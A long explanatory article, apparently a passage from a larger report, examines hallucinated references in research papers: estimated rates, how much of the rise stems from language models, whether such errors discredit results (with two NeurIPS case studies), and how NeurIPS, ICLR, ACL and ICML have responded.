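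By 2025, these less experienced authors had caught up in the number of papers they published. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are helping inexperienced or careless researchers produce many inaccurate papers. That may be true, but some catching up would happen anyway, because a doctoral student with no papers in 2022 would normally have several by 2025, while an established professor's output may hardly change.

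Hallucinated references often name well-known researchers. On arXiv, the names were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any existing researcher, because many are invented. But when a name did match, the researcher tended to have 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The names were also more often male, by 6.4 percentage points. Famous names appear more often in language models' training text, which would explain why the models produce them more often when making up references.

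Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references in these papers also favored prominent researchers. They think language models recommended many of those too, and that this affects who gets credit more than the false references do. The evidence for this is weaker because, although they compared papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists, beginners may cite famous people more often whether or not they use a chatbot.

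Few false references get removed. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. They also estimate that 79% of hallucinated references in arXiv submissions get past the moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. In Topaz's audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had no correction or retraction when the team checked.

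### Comparing the rates

People often mix up the share of papers affected and the share of references that are hallucinated, which can differ by a factor of 50. If one reference in 1,000 were hallucinated and every paper had 50 references, about 5% of papers would contain at least one. The latest figures from each count are:

| Count | Papers covered | Share of papers | Share of references |
|---|---|---|---|
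| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.05% with at least one; 0.6% with at least two | About 0.04% |
| Russinovich | NeurIPS 2025 | About 5% with at least two | Usually below 1% across four conferences |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 2.59% with at least one | Not counted |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education | 2.3% with at least one (one conference, 2026) | 0.03% (all venues, 2021–2026) |
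| Zhao and colleagues | Four libraries, August 2025 | Up by 2 to 23 percentage points since 2020 | 0.21% to 1.91% |
| Lancet audit | PubMed Central, early 2026 | 0.36% with at least one | About 0.014% |

GPTZero's reference-level rate is based on an assumed 50 references per paper. The rate for the Lancet audit is based on the assumption that papers in early 2026 had the average number of checkable references.

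Readers can't use the table to rank fields because the studies' methods differ too much. The two results for PubMed Central are further apart than most of the results for different fields. Comparing fields within a single study is safer, and Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields.

The counts agree much better on the trend. Sakai and colleagues found a ninefold increase in the share of affected papers in one year, and the Lancet audit found a tenfold increase in about three years. Each team used the same method throughout, so its counts can show a real increase even if the method misses most cases.

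### How much of the rise comes from language models?

Rates from before ChatGPT are the best evidence that language models caused most of the rise. Typing errors, lazy copying and faulty databases all existed in 2021, so if they explained the recent rates, the rates in older papers should be about as high.

Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of unmatched references stayed roughly level for almost three years before it rose. The pattern appeared in four libraries whose references reached the researchers in different formats, so a fault in one extraction program couldn't easily explain it. Denny and colleagues searched papers back to 2021 and found hallucinated references only in the most recent ones. This is close to the test GPTZero hasn't reported, although the people checking worked from the original papers and could presumably see the dates.

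Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the writing in arXiv abstracts came from language models. Subfields with higher estimates had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44. That is a clear link, but differences in AI writing would account for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields.

Both large studies found that the steep rise began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Topaz told 林 that biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. That delay would explain a rise in the second half of 2023, but not one a year later. It also can't explain why Zhao and colleagues saw the same timing in preprints, which appear online soon after submission. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the change came when AI tools began to search for literature and compile references by themselves. This fits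 the dates better, but they didn't test it.

Other things have changed since 2022. Topaz thinks paper mills, which sell ready-made papers, and changes in how journals are indexed and reviewed contributed to the rise, but says the audit didn't establish the cause. Paper mills can use language models too, so the explanations overlap. Recent papers also cite recent work that databases may not have added yet, which could make the newest references look worse than older ones did at the same age.

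Sakai and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much such problems matter. The share of papers with an unmatched title rose from 14.3% in 2024 to 18.1% in 2025, an increase of 3.8 percentage points. Somebody who used only the excess over the previous year would attribute all of that to hallucination. The hand check confirmed an increase of 2.3 points, or about 60% of it. The checkers were cautious and stopped short of counting doubtful cases, so the real proportion may be higher. (Their study has no papers from before ChatGPT, so 2024 is an imperfect baseline.)

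Even a perfect baseline would show only how many extra false references there are, not who or what produced a particular one. In the example with 10 unmatched references per 1,000, a language model probably produced 6 of them, but an author accused over any one of the 10 would still have a 40% chance of being innocent.

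## Does a hallucinated reference discredit the paper?

A hallucinated reference doesn't by itself show that a paper's results are wrong. It is fairly good evidence that nobody checked the reference list properly, and it does some harm to readers and to the researchers whose work it misreports. Much of the argument over GPTZero's report treats these three issues as one, so one side defends the results while the other attacks the authors' carelessness.

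### Can the results still be right?

The NeurIPS board told Goldman in a statement that it would take "significantly more effort" to work out what the finding meant. It added that even if 1.1% of the papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". Its only example was an author who asks a model for BibTeX and gets garbled details of a real paper.

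Logically, it is hard to dispute that a paper's results can be valid despite a hallucinated reference. The main evidence in a machine learning paper is usually its own experiment or proof, and a false entry in the bibliography changes neither. The listed paper on heavy-tailed rewards, for example, has two false references that seem to support a remark that heavy tails are common. If that remark were wrong, the paper might be less useful, but its proofs would still hold.

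The board's defence is weaker when a paper relies on earlier work for claims it doesn't support on its own. A proof that takes a step from a nonexistent article is incomplete, and a survey consists almost entirely of claims about other people's papers. The board didn't tell Goldman whether any of the affected papers relied on earlier work in this way.

Jessica Hullman thinks the board is asking the wrong question. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so she wants conferences to treat invented references like invented experimental results. In her view, it doesn't matter how many a paper contains, whether they were accidental, or how likely its main conclusions are to be correct.

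That comparison only partly works. If someone invents an experiment, there is no evidence, because nobody did it. A reference points to evidence somewhere else, which still exists if a model has merely garbled the details. A reference with nothing real behind it is closer to Hullman's case, but the damage depends on what the authors used it for. One commenter on her post similarly suggests judging a false reference by the kind of statement it supports.

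Hullman also uses a narrower definition than GPTZero, calling a reference hallucinated only if an average reader couldn't identify the cited paper in a reasonable time. About a dozen of GPTZero's 100 entries have the same title as a real work, so most of those wouldn't meet her definition, and her argument doesn't apply to them.

### Is a rare error a harmless one?

TechCrunch dismissed the false references as "statistically, zero" while underestimating the total number of references. If papers average 50 references, only about one in 2,400 is on GPTZero's list.

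But an error can still be serious for the paper that contains it, even if such errors are rare across the conference. The errors are also unevenly spread, with 28 of the 100 in four papers.

TechCrunch also wrote that an inaccurate citation doesn't negate a paper's research. The board made the same argument, which would be just as strong if false references were common.

### What does it say about the authors?

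Hullman argues that authors who use a model for their references and don't leave time to check them either don't understand the mistakes models make or don't prioritize getting the facts right. Machine learning researchers have little excuse for not knowing about these mistakes, so she usually concludes the second.

This is a good argument about whoever prepared the reference list, but a weaker one about the other authors, who may have spent months checking the experiments and never opened the BibTeX file.

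Andrew Gelman, the statistician who runs the blog where Hullman posted, writes in the comments that when someone finds a major error in a published data analysis, the authors always say it doesn't affect the conclusions. This makes him wonder why they did the analysis at all. He likewise asks why papers include references if they don't matter. He thinks researchers who dismiss errors may be serious about their conclusions but not about the research, though he doesn't think machine learning research is unserious.

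He criticizes how people respond to an error more than the error itself. Shmatko and colleagues print only one response from authors, in which the AutoSciDACT team admitted the mistake and supplied the correct reference. The board played down the errors, but it hadn't written any of the papers.

Gelman also accepts that errors can enter during editing, as one did when a copy editor changed a paper of his. Raghu, another commenter, says that citing a hallucinated reference amounts to admitting that none of the authors even glanced at the works they cite. That doesn't follow, because Hullman's friend had a full and correct list before a model added a false entry. A false reference shows that nobody compared the final list with the sources, which is a smaller failing than never having read them.

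A hallucinated reference may still be a reason to trust the authors less. One commenter compares them to an expert witness who cites a nonexistent source. The rest of the testimony may be right, but the witness now has to do more to convince the court.

Hullman worries more that if a leading conference suggests false references may not matter much, authors will keep taking chances with how much work they hand over to a model. She doesn't much mind whether NeurIPS lets the 2025 authors correct their papers, as long as it makes clear that it won't tolerate such references in future. The board's statement doesn't address her worry about incentives, which would be reasonable even if every result in the 51 papers were correct.

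### What do readers lose?

Tian argued to Goldman that references help researchers trace and reproduce AI results. That holds for references to a method, a dataset or an earlier result, but the argument is much weaker for references that support a background remark. A researcher who wants to reproduce an experiment will also often get more help from the paper's code.

Ansari argues more broadly against what the study calls the "harmless error" argument. According to Ansari, false references make a claim look supported when it isn't, stop readers from tracing a finding to its source, and credit the wrong people. Ansari adds that even when a paper's mathematics is sound, its false references corrupt the entire network of knowledge, because research builds on earlier work through references.

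The three harms are real, but the last claim is exaggerated. A reference to a nonexistent paper doesn't change the links between real papers, though it becomes a bigger problem if other authors copy it. Ansari also calls such references "fundamentally fraudulent, whether or not the fraud was intentional", but concedes that the study can't determine intent. "False" is a better word, because fraud normally means deliberate deception.

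It's easy to underestimate how much time readers waste looking for a fake reference. As a joke, one commenter on Hullman's post once made up a reference to an article on self-defence by "Smith" and "Wesson", and several readers complained that they couldn't find it.

Another commenter would rather come across a hallucinated reference than a real one that doesn't support the claim, because the hallucinated one is quicker to detect. This has some merit, since a search can show in a minute that an article doesn't exist, but it may take an hour to read a real one and discover that it's about something else. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, a 2026 post on the website of the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, counts both kinds as hallucinated if an AI system produced them. GPTZero's list covers only references whose details are false, so it can't show how often the listed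 papers misrepresent real work.

Hallucinated references also burden readers of sound papers. A reply in the same discussion compares running every paper through a reference checker to testing every $10 bill for forgery, which people would have to do even though most bills are genuine.

### A paper with one garbled reference

*Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether language models can judge when it is appropriate to share information. It finds that ambiguous context is a major obstacle and presents a method for clarifying it.

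GPTZero lists one reference from this paper, the entry for the MuSR reasoning test. The entry has the right title but one wrong author, two missing authors and the wrong conference.

This error is no reason to doubt the paper's findings, which come from the team's own experiments on decisions about sharing information. MuSR exists and readers can find it by its title, so they can check what the paper cites it for.

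It's also weak evidence of carelessness. Someone failed to compare one entry with its source, but the mistake is easy to overlook. RefChecker's rule on author lists would not flag it, because three of the four names match. Hullman's definition would exclude it too.

The error does a small harm to the record, because two people lose credit for their work and a third gets credit for something they didn't do. Yi and colleagues posted a new version of the paper on 26 January 2026, five days after Goldman's article. The timing suggests they were fixing the reference.

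### A paper with 13 false references

The paper with the most entries on GPTZero's list, *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025), is a much harder case for the board. Park and Cho look for a more efficient way to measure how unsure a language model is. One existing approach is to ask the model the same question many times and see how much the answers differ in meaning. Models tend to repeat themselves, so this can take many attempts. Park and Cho steer each new answer away from the earlier ones, then adjust the statistics to correct for the steering.

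Park posted a revised version on 23 January 2026, two days after Goldman's article. It contains none of the 13 false references. Seven of them share a first author's surname, a year and a broad subject with a real paper in the revised list:

| False reference | Likely original |
|---|---|
| Nuo Lou, 2023, "Dsp: Diffusion-based span prediction for masked text modeling" | Aaron Lou, 2023, "Discrete diffusion modeling by estimating the ratios of the data distribution" |
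| Sheng Shi, 2024, "Maskgpt: Uniform denoising diffusion for language" | Jiaxin Shi, 2024, "Simplified and generalized masked diffusion for discrete data" |
| A. Sahoo, 2024, "inatk: Iterative noise aware text denoising" | Subham Sahoo, 2024, "Simple and effective masked diffusion language models" |
| X. Ou, 2024, "Tuqdm: Token unmasking with quantized diffusion models" | Jingyang Ou, 2024, "Your absorbing discrete diffusion secretly models the conditional distributions of clean data" |
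| Franz Aichberger, 2025, "Semantically diverse language generation" | Lukas Aichberger, 2025, "Improving uncertainty estimation through semantically diverse language generation" |
| Maria Glushkova, 2021, "Uncertainty estimation in neural text regression" | Taisiya Glushkova, 2021, "Uncertainty-aware machine translation evaluation" |
| Srinivasan Kadavath, 2022, "Answer me this: Self-verifying large language models" | Saurav Kadavath, 2022, "Language models (mostly) know what they know" |

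Shmatko and colleagues had suggested a possible original for only one of these seven, the Aichberger entry. The other six looked entirely made up, so GPTZero's full list probably contains more garbled references to real papers than its comments indicate.

The pattern fits the board's explanation well. People write a surname and a year in a draft, and four of the 13 entries list their authors in the form "Nuo Lou and et al.". Someone may have given a model notes such as "Lou et al., 2023" and asked it to fill in the rest. Or the model may have suggested the papers itself and got only the surnames and years right.

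Most of the seven references support background statements, so getting those references wrong wouldn't change any measurement. In the revised version, Park and Cho cite the first four when they introduce a newer type of language model, which fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. They cite the Kadavath paper when they mention that other researchers have tried getting models to state their own confidence.

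The Aichberger paper matters much more, because Park and Cho take both their definition of uncertainty and the main rival method in their experiments from it. Their own method scored higher than this rival in nine of 11 comparisons, often by a small margin. They wrote their own version of the rival method and suspect that a simplification in it may explain one of its weaker results. Readers therefore need the original paper to judge whether the comparison was fair.

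That paper is the easiest of the seven to find, because the false title is the last four words of the real one. Park and Cho also seem to have known the paper well. They describe the rival method as replacing the most informative word in a finished answer and continuing from there. This matches *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), which scores each word by how much it contributes to the meaning.

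So even 13 false references give little reason to think the experiments are wrong, but they are much stronger evidence of carelessness than the single MuSR entry. The revised list has 65 references, so if the original was about as long, about a fifth of its references were false. Three entries had arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX", which anyone reading through the list would have noticed.

The revision missed some errors too. It credits AmbigQA, one of the four sets of test questions, to Sewon Min, Mike Lewis and Daniel Jurafsky, but Lewis and Jurafsky aren't among its authors. It also lists "Weizhu Liu" as an author of DeBERTa, the model that Park and Cho adapted to compare the meanings of answers. That looks like a blend of two real authors' names, Xiaodong Liu and Weizhu Chen. Another version of the paper has the right name. Neither entry is in GPTZero's table. Both works are central to the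 experiments, but a reader can find them by name, so these errors don't undermine the results either.

Other researchers still cite the paper. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (September 2026) cites it like any other earlier work. That is only one example, and a citation doesn't mean that anyone has repeated the experiments.

### Do false references go with other faults?

A false reference would be a useful warning sign if papers with one were more likely to have wrong results. There is very little evidence either way. GPTZero and Ansari examined the references and didn't rerun any experiments or check any proofs.

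The missing number is how much more common hallucinated references are in papers with wrong results than in sound ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one paper in ten has a serious error in its results:

| How many times more common false references are in flawed papers | Chance that a paper with one is flawed |
|---|---|
| Equally common | 10% |
| 2 times | 18% |
| 5 times | 36% |
| 9 times | 50% |

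The true ratio could be well above one if careless authors are careless about everything. But copying out a reference and running an experiment are different tasks, and different people often do them. Under these assumptions, the ratio would have to exceed nine before a paper with a false reference was more likely than not to contain a serious error.

GPTZero's AI-text flags and the poor ICLR ratings don't show whether a hallucinated reference discredits a paper, because the company published neither for the papers without hallucinated references. Neither of the two papers above has an AI-text flag, and Russinovich's team found likely hallucinated references even in award-winning papers.

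According to a commenter on Hullman's post, a December 2025 article in *Science* found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of acceptance in papers written without a language model, but with a lower chance in papers written with one. This suggests that sophisticated prose is a poor sign of quality when a model helped to write it, but it doesn't show that false references are a sign of bad results.

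Later corrections also provide little evidence about whether a paper's results are right. The AutoSciDACT team corrected its references, as did Park and Cho, but neither correction is evidence of a mistake in the results. The *Lancet* audit found that affected papers rarely get a correction of any kind, so the absence of corrections to the results is only weak evidence that they are right.

A better test would pair each listed paper with a similar one whose references are all genuine, and ask people to rerun the code and check the proofs without knowing which papers were listed.

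## What have conferences done since?

ICLR and ACL both rejected papers in 2026 for citing works that don't exist, and ACL rejected more than 100 that it had already accepted. NeurIPS has a rule that could let it withdraw published papers for the same reason. It is unclear whether NeurIPS has used that rule against any of the 51 papers on GPTZero's list.

### Did NeurIPS already have a rule?

Shmatko and colleagues write that under NeurIPS's policy on language models, hallucinated references are grounds for a paper's "rejection or revocation". This is roughly right but makes the policy sound stricter than it is.

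The 2025 NeurIPS policy, as worded online in April 2026, let authors use any tool. They didn't have to declare a language model if they used it only for writing, editing or formatting. NeurIPS made authors responsible for everything in the paper, including the references, and told them to make sure there were "no citations of non-existent material".

NeurIPS also reserved the right to investigate a paper at any time, even after the conference, and to revoke its publication status if it found a violation. One of its examples of a violation is using references from a language model without checking that they are correct, exist and suit the context. So NeurIPS can revoke a paper over a hallucinated reference, but only after an investigation, and it isn't required to. NeurIPS doesn't mention rejection in this passage, but a conference that can revoke a published paper can presumably also reject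 one under review.

That example covers only references that came from a model. To apply it, an investigator would have to determine how an error happened, which is very hard from the finished paper, as the DeepFM entry shows. The policy's general requirement that all content be correct avoids this problem because it applies whatever the cause.

The policy is also hard to reconcile with the board's statement to Goldman in January. The board's innocent explanation was that an author might ask a model for BibTeX. An author who does this without checking the result commits the violation in the policy's example, which NeurIPS lists under content that is "not scientifically sound". The board didn't mention that the conference's rules already prohibited this.

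### What happened to the listed papers?

The known corrections came from the authors, who revised their preprints or, in the AutoSciDACT team's case, sent GPTZero the right details.

A new preprint doesn't change the copy in the conference proceedings, which is the official publication. It isn't clear whether NeurIPS has replaced, annotated or withdrawn any of those copies, or whether it opened an investigation. A few days after the report, Jessica Hullman wrote that it wouldn't surprise her if the leadership erred on the side of the authors.

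### The rule for NeurIPS 2026

In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS calls hallucinated citations a violation of its Code of Conduct. Unlike the example in the 2025 policy, that statement has no condition about whether the authors checked.

The sentence doesn't set a penalty either. NeurIPS has a separate Code of Ethics, and the handbook's penalties for violating it include revoking a paper, informing the authors' institutions, giving their names to other conferences and restricting their participation in future meetings. It is unclear whether NeurIPS would impose such severe penalties for hallucinated references.

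Authors may also make minor changes to their papers for a short period after the 2026 conference, which would make it easy to fix a false reference found during that time. GPTZero published its list about six weeks after the 2025 meeting ended, so a similar report could easily come too late.

The 2026 conference takes place this month, with workshops in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta from 11 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). As of 5 December, nobody seems to have published a scan of its accepted papers, so there is no evidence yet on whether the new wording has made authors more careful.

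### ICLR checked papers before deciding on them

ICLR was already rejecting papers over hallucinated references before GPTZero's first scan. In a notice of 19 November 2025, ICLR (2025) called them a violation of its Code of Ethics and promised to desk-reject any paper that contained them (reject it without judging its science). Under the same notice, reviewers who wrote very poor reviews that cited nonexistent papers could have their own submissions rejected.

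At that point, ICLR depended on area chairs to notice the problem. It planned to use AI-text detectors to choose papers for a closer look, but would act only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or a hallucinated reference.

GPTZero's plan to check all 20,000 submissions worried Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta. She told BetaKit that the tool would wrongly flag 200 of them if it were 99% accurate.

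Her worry was justified, but the calculation treats each paper as a single decision, and the tool checks every reference. If it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references and each paper had 50, the chance of at least one false flag in a paper would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

That would be nearly 8,000 papers. An automatic penalty would therefore have been a disaster.

ICLR's retrospective (2026) describes a system that extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several databases and on the web. The system wrongly flagged some references, including papers whose non-English titles the submitting authors had translated into English. An area chair therefore checked the flagged references, and then the program chairs checked all of them again, so at least three people reviewed each flagged submission. ICLR desk-rejected every submission with a confirmed hallucinated reference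 and let authors appeal.

The retrospective doesn't name the system, but it may well have been GPTZero's. Tian told Goldman that ICLR had hired the company, and the retrospective's description matches Cui's explanation of the tool.

ICLR also doesn't report how many papers it rejected for this reason, but the number can't exceed the 779 it desk-rejected for all reasons, which were 4.0% of its 19,525 valid submissions. GPTZero's sample had a rate of 17%.

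Withdrawals could explain part of the difference. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and most of the 50 papers GPTZero listed had ratings low enough that withdrawing made sense. But 17% of all submissions is about 3,250 papers. Even if all 779 desk rejections were for hallucinated references, about half of the withdrawn papers would also need to have contained one to reach that total. That seems unlikely, so either ICLR's check missed many papers, its chairs were stricter about what counted as a hallucinated reference, or GPTZero's 300 papers weren't typical.

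For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires authors to include a statement on their use of AI. In the sample statement in its AI policy, the authors confirm that they have reviewed all AI-assisted work. ICLR still treats a substantial falsehood from a language model as an ethics violation, but now writes that it "might lead to desk rejection", which gives the chairs more discretion than the promise of November 2025 did. Authors are due to get their decisions on 9 December.

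### ACL rejected papers it had accepted

ACL 2026 is the clearest example of a strict penalty. Papers first go through ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service, and authors then submit the reviewed papers to the conference. Reviewers noticed many nonexistent references at the first stage, and the submissions containing them were desk-rejected.

In their message in ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), the program chairs say they scanned the camera-ready versions with a tool called WisPaper. They and the senior area chairs then examined every flagged reference. They confirmed that more than 100 accepted papers cited works that didn't exist, and rejected all of those papers.

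The conference accepted 2,296 papers for its main programme and 2,163 for Findings, a companion publication, so at least 2.2% of the 4,459 accepted papers were affected. (The totals may or may not include the rejected papers, but this hardly changes the percentage.) That rate is about twice GPTZero's figure for NeurIPS and close to the 2.59% that Sakai and colleagues found at ACL and its sister conferences the previous year.

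Sakai and colleagues also found more than 100 affected papers in the EMNLP 2025 main conference and Findings, but only after EMNLP had accepted them. Their study appears in the ACL 2026 proceedings, from which the chairs had just removed a similar number of affected papers.

ACL said in its statement that it rejected the papers under its ethics policy, regardless of whether a person or a model had written the references. Its executive approved *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, by Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024), in June 2024 and the latest revision in September 2025. About 98% of the papers put forward for ACL 2026 came from review rounds after that revision, so authors can't fairly complain that the policy was new.

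The chairs were right to leave the cause out of it, because they could establish that a cited work didn't exist but could rarely have established who or what invented it. But they went too far in calling the use of a model to generate false citations "equally unacceptable" to fabricating them. Unlike someone who makes up a source, a person who trusts a chatbot's reference list may not know that a source is false. The chairs didn't need the comparison, because failing to check is enough to break the rule.

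The chairs expressed regret, noting that some authors might already have made travel plans. According to a later update to the statement, the ACL executive decided that affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. The update doesn't explain whether authors could reuse their old reviews. The statement also doesn't mention an appeal, list the rejected papers or report how many flags the chairs dismissed. Public objections from the authors are hard to find. The authors may have accepted the finding or not wanted to draw attention to it.

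Resubmitting has become riskier since then. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), the May 2026 round received about 17,000 submissions, compared with 10,518 in January. From October, the service reviews only as many papers as it has reviewers for. Each submission must come with a qualified reviewer or chair, or enter a lottery for any remaining places. Newcomers whose paper ACL accepted and then rejected could now need to win that lottery to have it reviewed again.

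### Limits on submissions

ACL Rolling Review introduced the lottery because submissions were growing much faster than the number of reviewers, and because 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. It wasn't responding to false references in particular. ICLR has a similar rule for 2027. If none of a paper's authors has published at a major machine learning venue, each of them may submit only one such paper. Nobody may submit more than 20 papers in total.

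These limits may still reduce hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues found them more often in papers by small and early-career teams, and someone who can submit only one paper has more reason to check it. But the limits also restrict careful newcomers. Attard-Frost suggested a fee that rises with each paper a first author submits, which would put more of the burden on people who submit a lot.

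### ICML, preprint servers and journals

ICML, the third large machine learning conference, desk-rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of its submissions. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the conference rejected the submissions of 398 reviewers because they had broken rules on language models that they had explicitly agreed to follow when reviewing. Unlike ACL's rejections, these had nothing to do with false references.

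ICML authors may use language models but are fully responsible for any resulting plagiarism or misconduct, according to besthub.dev's summary of the rules, *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?* The summary doesn't mention nonexistent references.

ICML now also makes the originally submitted version of each accepted paper public, so anyone can check whether a false reference was there during review.

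Zhao and colleagues' estimates for arXiv and bioRxiv suggest that preprint servers and journals stop only a fraction of these references. Some editors do more than correct the paper. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed researchers to tell them they had been falsely cited. One of them, Sarah S. Richardson, had seen hallucinated citations in students' work but was surprised to find one involving her own work.

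That email alerts the people whose names appear on invented papers. They have an interest in the record too, and they may never find out if the conference only rejects the submission. Neither ICLR nor ACL mentions contacting them.

### Why a text detector is weaker evidence

NeurIPS has also rejected papers for how they were written. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) to the track with the help of Pangram, a detector of AI-written text.

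Pangram splits a paper into short passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. The track chairs rejected 77 papers because Pangram flagged at least 90% of their passages. They rejected the other 101 using lower cut-offs because they had a further reason for suspicion, such as an author who had declared no AI use. Authors could not normally appeal any of these 178 rejections. Another 123 papers could avoid rejection if their authors produced earlier drafts to show that the ideas were their own.

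The chairs tested the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged none of them. In small tests, it also didn't flag text that a model had only proofread or lightly edited. Even so, the chairs concede that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly often look the same as those who break the rule.

A missing source is better evidence than a detector's score because other people can check whether the source exists. If the chairs have made a mistake, the author can settle the matter by sending them the cited work. An author disputing a detector's score has no comparable proof and has to reconstruct how they wrote the paper. A nonexistent source is also a fault in the paper whoever wrote it, while the score concerns only how the text was produced.

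### What does each choice cost?

The three conferences' approaches differ in almost every respect:

| | ICLR 2026 | ACL 2026 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of check | Before decisions | By reviewers during review; by software after acceptance | By reviewers during review; investigation possible at any time |
| What counts | Nonexistent works and egregiously wrong details | Nonexistent works | Unchecked references from a model |
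| Who confirms | At least three people, including program chairs | Program chairs and senior area chairs | Not stated |
| Number needed | One | No minimum stated | No minimum stated |
| Penalty | Desk rejection | Rejection, then normal resubmission | Possible loss of publication status |
| Appeal | Yes | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Because ACL scanned papers late, reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs wasted time on more than 100 papers that the conference then threw out. If each paper needs three new reviews, that adds at least 300 reviews for a service that already can't find enough reviewers.

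The chairs had a reason to wait, since accepted papers no longer had to be anonymous. Waiting also left them fewer papers to check. Scanning all 12,148 submissions would have meant checking almost three times as many, though the software would have cost only about $490 in total at RefChecker's price. Having people confirm the flags takes more work, but ICLR managed it for even more submissions.

Scanning only at submission isn't enough, because authors can add false references while preparing the camera-ready version. ICLR's retrospective describes a check of submissions only. ACL's chairs recommend scanning at both stages, which seems right. The second scan should also be much less work, since people would need to check only the references that had changed.

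The choice between correction and rejection is harder. Most ACL authors could probably have fixed their reference lists in an afternoon, and reviewers had already judged the papers worth publishing. Rejection delayed that research and punished co-authors who may never have seen the bibliography.

But if correction is the worst that can happen, authors have little reason to check their references in advance, and this incentive worries Hullman. Looking up 50 references at two minutes each takes almost two hours, and an author who skips this has to do it later only if caught.

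Rejection makes the most sense at submission, when it delays the author by a few months but saves the reviewers' time. After acceptance, the reviews are already done, and somebody will have to review a rejected paper again. A conference could instead give authors a few days to supply the real source for each false reference and explain what it supports, then reject the papers whose authors can't. Judging by Park and Cho's revised list, this would separate many garbled sources from invented ones. It would take the chairs some time, but less than a new round of reviews.

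The definition of a false reference matters as much as the penalty. The MuSR entry in Yi and colleagues' paper would probably not count as false under ACL's wording, because the cited work exists. ACL might also have cleared other papers on GPTZero's list whose faulty entries have real titles. Under ICLR's wording, the chairs would have to decide whether the mistakes in the MuSR entry were egregious.

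Conferences could also require more than one false reference before imposing a penalty. On GPTZero's list, a minimum of two would spare 22 of the 51 papers, and a minimum of three would spare 47. A minimum of two would protect the DeepFM entry and other doubtful cases where the only evidence against the paper is a single mistake. But it would also excuse a paper whose only false reference supports an essential step in a proof, so counting false references is a poor substitute for checking what they were used for.

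An appeal over a missing source takes little effort, since an author who translated a title or cited a colleague's unpublished manuscript can usually explain this in one email. Chairs could save even more trouble by asking authors before rejecting a paper. ACL was well placed to do this because its chairs knew who the authors were by the time of its scan.
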